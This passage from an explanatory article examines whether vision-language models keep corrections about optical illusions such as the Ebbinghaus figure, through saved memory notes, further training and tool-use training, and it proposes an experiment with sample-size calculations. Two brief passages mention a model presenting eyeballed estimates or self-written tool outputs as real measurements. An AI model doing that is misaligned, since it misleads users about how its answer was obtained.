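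Bo and colleagues also found that when a model relies heavily on text and little on the picture, its written reasoning contains too little visual information for the system to work out what the model overlooked. A model that recognises an Ebbinghaus figure and gives the textbook explanation would leave this kind of record. The system might then draw a lesson about logic when the model's mistake was not comparing the circles.

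### Saving a fact or saving a procedure

The choice of what to save matters more for illusions than for most topics, because two nearly identical pictures can have opposite answers. A search for similar pictures will match a new copy of the original Ebbinghaus figure with last week's altered version. If the note saved with the altered version records that the circles differ in size, the service will retrieve a note about the right illusion that is wrong for the new picture, where the circles are the same size.

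Suppose that the model follows whatever the note says, and that any program it runs measures correctly. The notes then lead to these answers:

| Saved note | New picture, left larger | New picture, right larger | New picture, equal circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The left circle is larger" | right | wrong | wrong |
| "The circles differ" | right about the difference, but no help with the side | right about the difference, but no help with the side | wrong |
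| "Measure before answering" | right | right | right |

A service won't always retrieve the note, and a model won't always follow it. If the service retrieves the note for 80% of the pictures and the model follows it in 75% of those cases, the note affects 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the answers. The other 40% are as accurate as they would be without the note.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the pattern. On its own, a model gets 20% of altered images and 90% of originals right, and its measurements give the right verdict 95% of the time. If it were asked only whether the circles are the same size or different, it would score as follows.

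| Saved note | Altered | Originals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| "The circles differ" | 68% | 36% | 52% |
| "Measure before answering" | 65% | 93% | 79% |

The saved fact scores three points higher on altered images, so a user who tried only those would prefer it. Across both kinds of image combined, it does worse than no note.

The procedure's weak point is that the model may not follow it. o4-mini used Python on only about 7% of illusion questions when left to decide, and no study appears to measure how often a saved note would change that. Even an instruction in the question itself doesn't always work. When told to count objects, two Molmo models pointed at them in 63% of cases. If the new session has no code tool, the model can't follow the note, and it may estimate the widths by eye and present the estimates as measurements.

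The wording of a note affects both whether the model retrieves it and how the model uses it. A note filed under "Ebbinghaus illusion" may not come up for a Müller-Lyer figure or for a drawing that the model doesn't recognise. A more useful note would name the kind of question: "When someone asks whether two sizes, lengths, angles or colours in an image are equal, find the targets with code, print both values and apply the tolerance. If no code is available, say that the answer is an estimate."

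A correct saved note about measured sizes won't necessarily settle a question about appearance. The Claude models that Watanabe tested mostly gave illusory answers to such questions even when the prompt stated that the targets were equal.

### Further training on pictures

Training changes the weights, so its effects last into every later session without a note. It may teach the model to compare the targets, or only to give new answers to familiar pictures.

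The most relevant published result on illusions concerns colour. Mao and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, after training on both physical and perceptual questions, answered most of them correctly for new pictures of the same type. There appears to be no comparable result for altered Ebbinghaus or Müller-Lyer figures. The DataCV 2026 challenge can't provide one because its rules prohibited training.

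One small experiment shows how narrow the benefit of training can be. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied pictures with letters, digits or Chinese characters hidden in a textured background. People can read the characters by squinting or stepping back. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,500 of these pictures, then tested it on about 1,100 others and on pictures that hide different things. They compared this with their own method, which gives the model blurred and shrunken copies of the picture without changing its weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

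| Hidden content | Before training | After training | Untrained, with blurred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, as in training | 11.6 | 22.9 | 77.9 |
| Animals | 33.5 | 31.5 | 92.5 |
| Clothes | 8.5 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.5 | 19.0 | 90.5 |
| Harmful images | 1.0 | 1.5 | 25.0 |

Training doubled accuracy on the kind of picture it covered but barely changed accuracy on the others. Tu and colleagues conclude that extra training alone can't reliably produce this kind of perception. A single training run on one small model is weak evidence for such a general claim. Hidden characters also pose a different problem from altered circles, because the model fails to see the characters and has no well-known answer to repeat.

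*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) addresses remembered answers more directly, though not illusions. It trains Qwen3-VL-8B only on text statements that contradict common sense, then tests the model on pictures that do the same. Average accuracy rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the rate of answers biased towards the usual case fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. If that rate is a share of all answers, remembered answers make up nearly all the errors both before and after training, since accuracy and bias add up to more than 98% each time.

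Training that does not target illusions can also help. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (2026) trained models on 1,630 tasks in spatial relations, scene description and action planning, and found that the models did better on what it calls situational illusions. However, 600 of the training images came from the same benchmark as the test images, so the models had already practised on similar scenes.

For the orange circles, the training set would need as many equal pairs as unequal ones. A model trained only on altered figures could score perfectly by learning to answer "different", which would put the overcorrection into its weights. Testing the model on figures left out of training would show whether it had learned anything more general.

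### Training with tools that are later removed

A model that has measured thousands of circles during training might get better at judging them by eye. Two studies test whether practice with visual tools has this effect. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct answers.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a tool for cropping and enlarging images. They tested 21 stages of each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool, and split the progress into two parts:

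change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without the tool + change in the gap between the two

Over the whole of training, 70% of the total change in Qwen2.5-VL and 78% in Qwen3-VL appeared without the tool. The models seem to have internalized most of what they learned from using the tool.

A second training run suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers repeated the training without a tool and compared how well the models did without one.

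| Model | Trained with the tool, tested without | Trained and tested without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.1% | 67.8% |

The results are almost the same, so the models probably improved because they practised on the questions. The tool seems to have added little that lasted after it was removed.

Training a procedure into a model's weights does not guarantee that the model follows it, and even after training, the models often failed to use the tool well. Ma and colleagues examined hard questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both before and after training, with and without the tool. They judged that the model should have used the tool in 82 of 100 sampled cases where it had not. In the 99 cases where it had, it cropped the wrong region 52 times and chose the right region but still answered wrongly 37 times.

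In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with tools still helps a model when the tools are removed. They took questions that the base model could answer only with a tool's output, and measured the share that a tool-trained model later solved without tools while a model trained without tools still failed. This share peaked at about 19% and fell to 14% by the end of training. It stayed at about 2% when resizing the picture had removed the necessary detail.

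The two studies can both be right. A model trained with tools can learn to solve some questions but fail others that a model trained without them learned to solve, leaving their average scores equal. However, the 14% may partly reflect chance. Cui and colleagues treat the 2% as the noise level, yet those questions are nearly impossible for either model without a tool, so the models' results would rarely differ by chance. Comparing two models both trained without tools would give a fairer estimate of the noise.

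Training aimed at this goal did better. In Cui and colleagues' method, the software gradually stops giving the model the tool's output. The model has to write the output it expects, and the training rewards it for matching the real one. The share of questions solved only through tool practice rose to 42%, compared with 27% when the software withdrew the tools abruptly halfway through and 13% when the training only penalised tool calls.

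The tools in that study read text, interpreted charts and located objects. None measured widths, but the study's check for lost detail suggests that circles would be suitable. The check runs the tool on the shrunken picture that the model receives, to see whether the output still gives the right answer. If circles of 100 and 90 pixels shrank to 38 and 34, a program would still find a difference of about 10%. This shows only that the information survives resizing, since the image encoder could still lose it.

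Such a model would also be harder to check, because it would write a line like "left 100, right 90" without running a program, and the line would look the same whether it came from the picture or from a memory of equal circles. In the study, the outputs the model wrote for itself scored 0.783 for agreement with the real outputs, so they were often imperfect.

### A test of all four places

An experiment could test whether a single correction lasts. The experimenter shows the model an altered Ebbinghaus figure, and the model gives the remembered answer, measures the circles and then states the correct result. The experimenter then asks about new pictures in five settings, two of which use saved memory, one with a saved fact and the other with a saved procedure.

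| Setting | What the model has besides the new picture |
|---|---|
| Same session | the full exchange that contains the correction |
| New session | nothing |
| New session, saved fact | the note "the circles differ" |
| New session, saved procedure | the note "measure before answering" |
| Further training | weights trained on equal and unequal pairs, with no exchange or note |

Running every setting with code on and off makes ten conditions. In the same-session setting, the experimenter should reset the conversation to the end of the correction before each new picture, so that answers to earlier test pictures can't influence later ones. The experimenter should also test the notes twice, once saved in the service's own memory and once pasted into the prompt. If the pasted notes work and the saved ones don't, the service is failing to retrieve them.

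Each condition needs original and altered images, with the larger circle on the left in half of the altered ones. It also needs both ring layouts and controls without rings. A few Müller-Lyer figures would show whether the correction extends to illusions without circles.

The number of pictures depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose accuracy on altered images is *p*₁ = 20% without a correction and *p*₂ = 40% with one. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84. With *p* as the average of the two accuracies, here 30%, the number of images per condition is:

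*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The first root is √0.42 = 0.648 and the second is √0.40 = 0.632. The sum in brackets is then 1.270 + 0.532 = 1.802, and its square is 3.249. Dividing by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 81.2, so each condition needs 82 altered images. The number changes quickly with the size of the improvement:

| Accuracy on altered images | Images needed per condition |
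|---|---|
| 20% against 30% | 294 |
| 20% against 40% | 82 |
| 20% against 60% | 23 |

GPT-4.1 gained 0.85 points with ViLoMem, and confirming that gain would take about 41,000 questions per condition by the same formula. Using the same pictures in every condition and comparing answers picture by picture usually reduces the number needed.

The 82 images have to be different drawings. Vo and colleagues used 198 altered images, but these were 66 drawings, each at three sizes, and a model that misjudges a drawing at one size will probably misjudge it at another. Asking about one picture many times doesn't help much either, since models tend to repeat their answers. A program such as Pyllusion can easily draw enough new figures.

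Adding 82 original images brings the total for the ten conditions to 1,640 answers. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% on originals takes 62 images per condition, so 82 is enough. The experimenter should choose the most important comparisons in advance, because with ten conditions some differences will look significant by chance.

The results have to report accuracy on original and altered images separately. In the DataCV 2026 ranking published by Guo and colleagues, two systems had similar averages of 59% and 57%, but the first got 83% of the original images and 35% of the altered ones right, while the second got 55% and 60%. A correction could move a model from the first pattern to the second without making it any better at telling equal circles from unequal ones.

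A correction has usefully lasted if the model is more accurate on altered images than it is in a new session without memory, and no less accurate on the originals. If the saved procedure achieves this only with code switched on, the note has led the model to keep measuring but has not improved its judgment by sight. Only the further-trained model could be expected to stay more accurate with code switched off and no note. Its results on the Müller-Lyer figures would show whether the improvement extends beyond the circles it was trained on.
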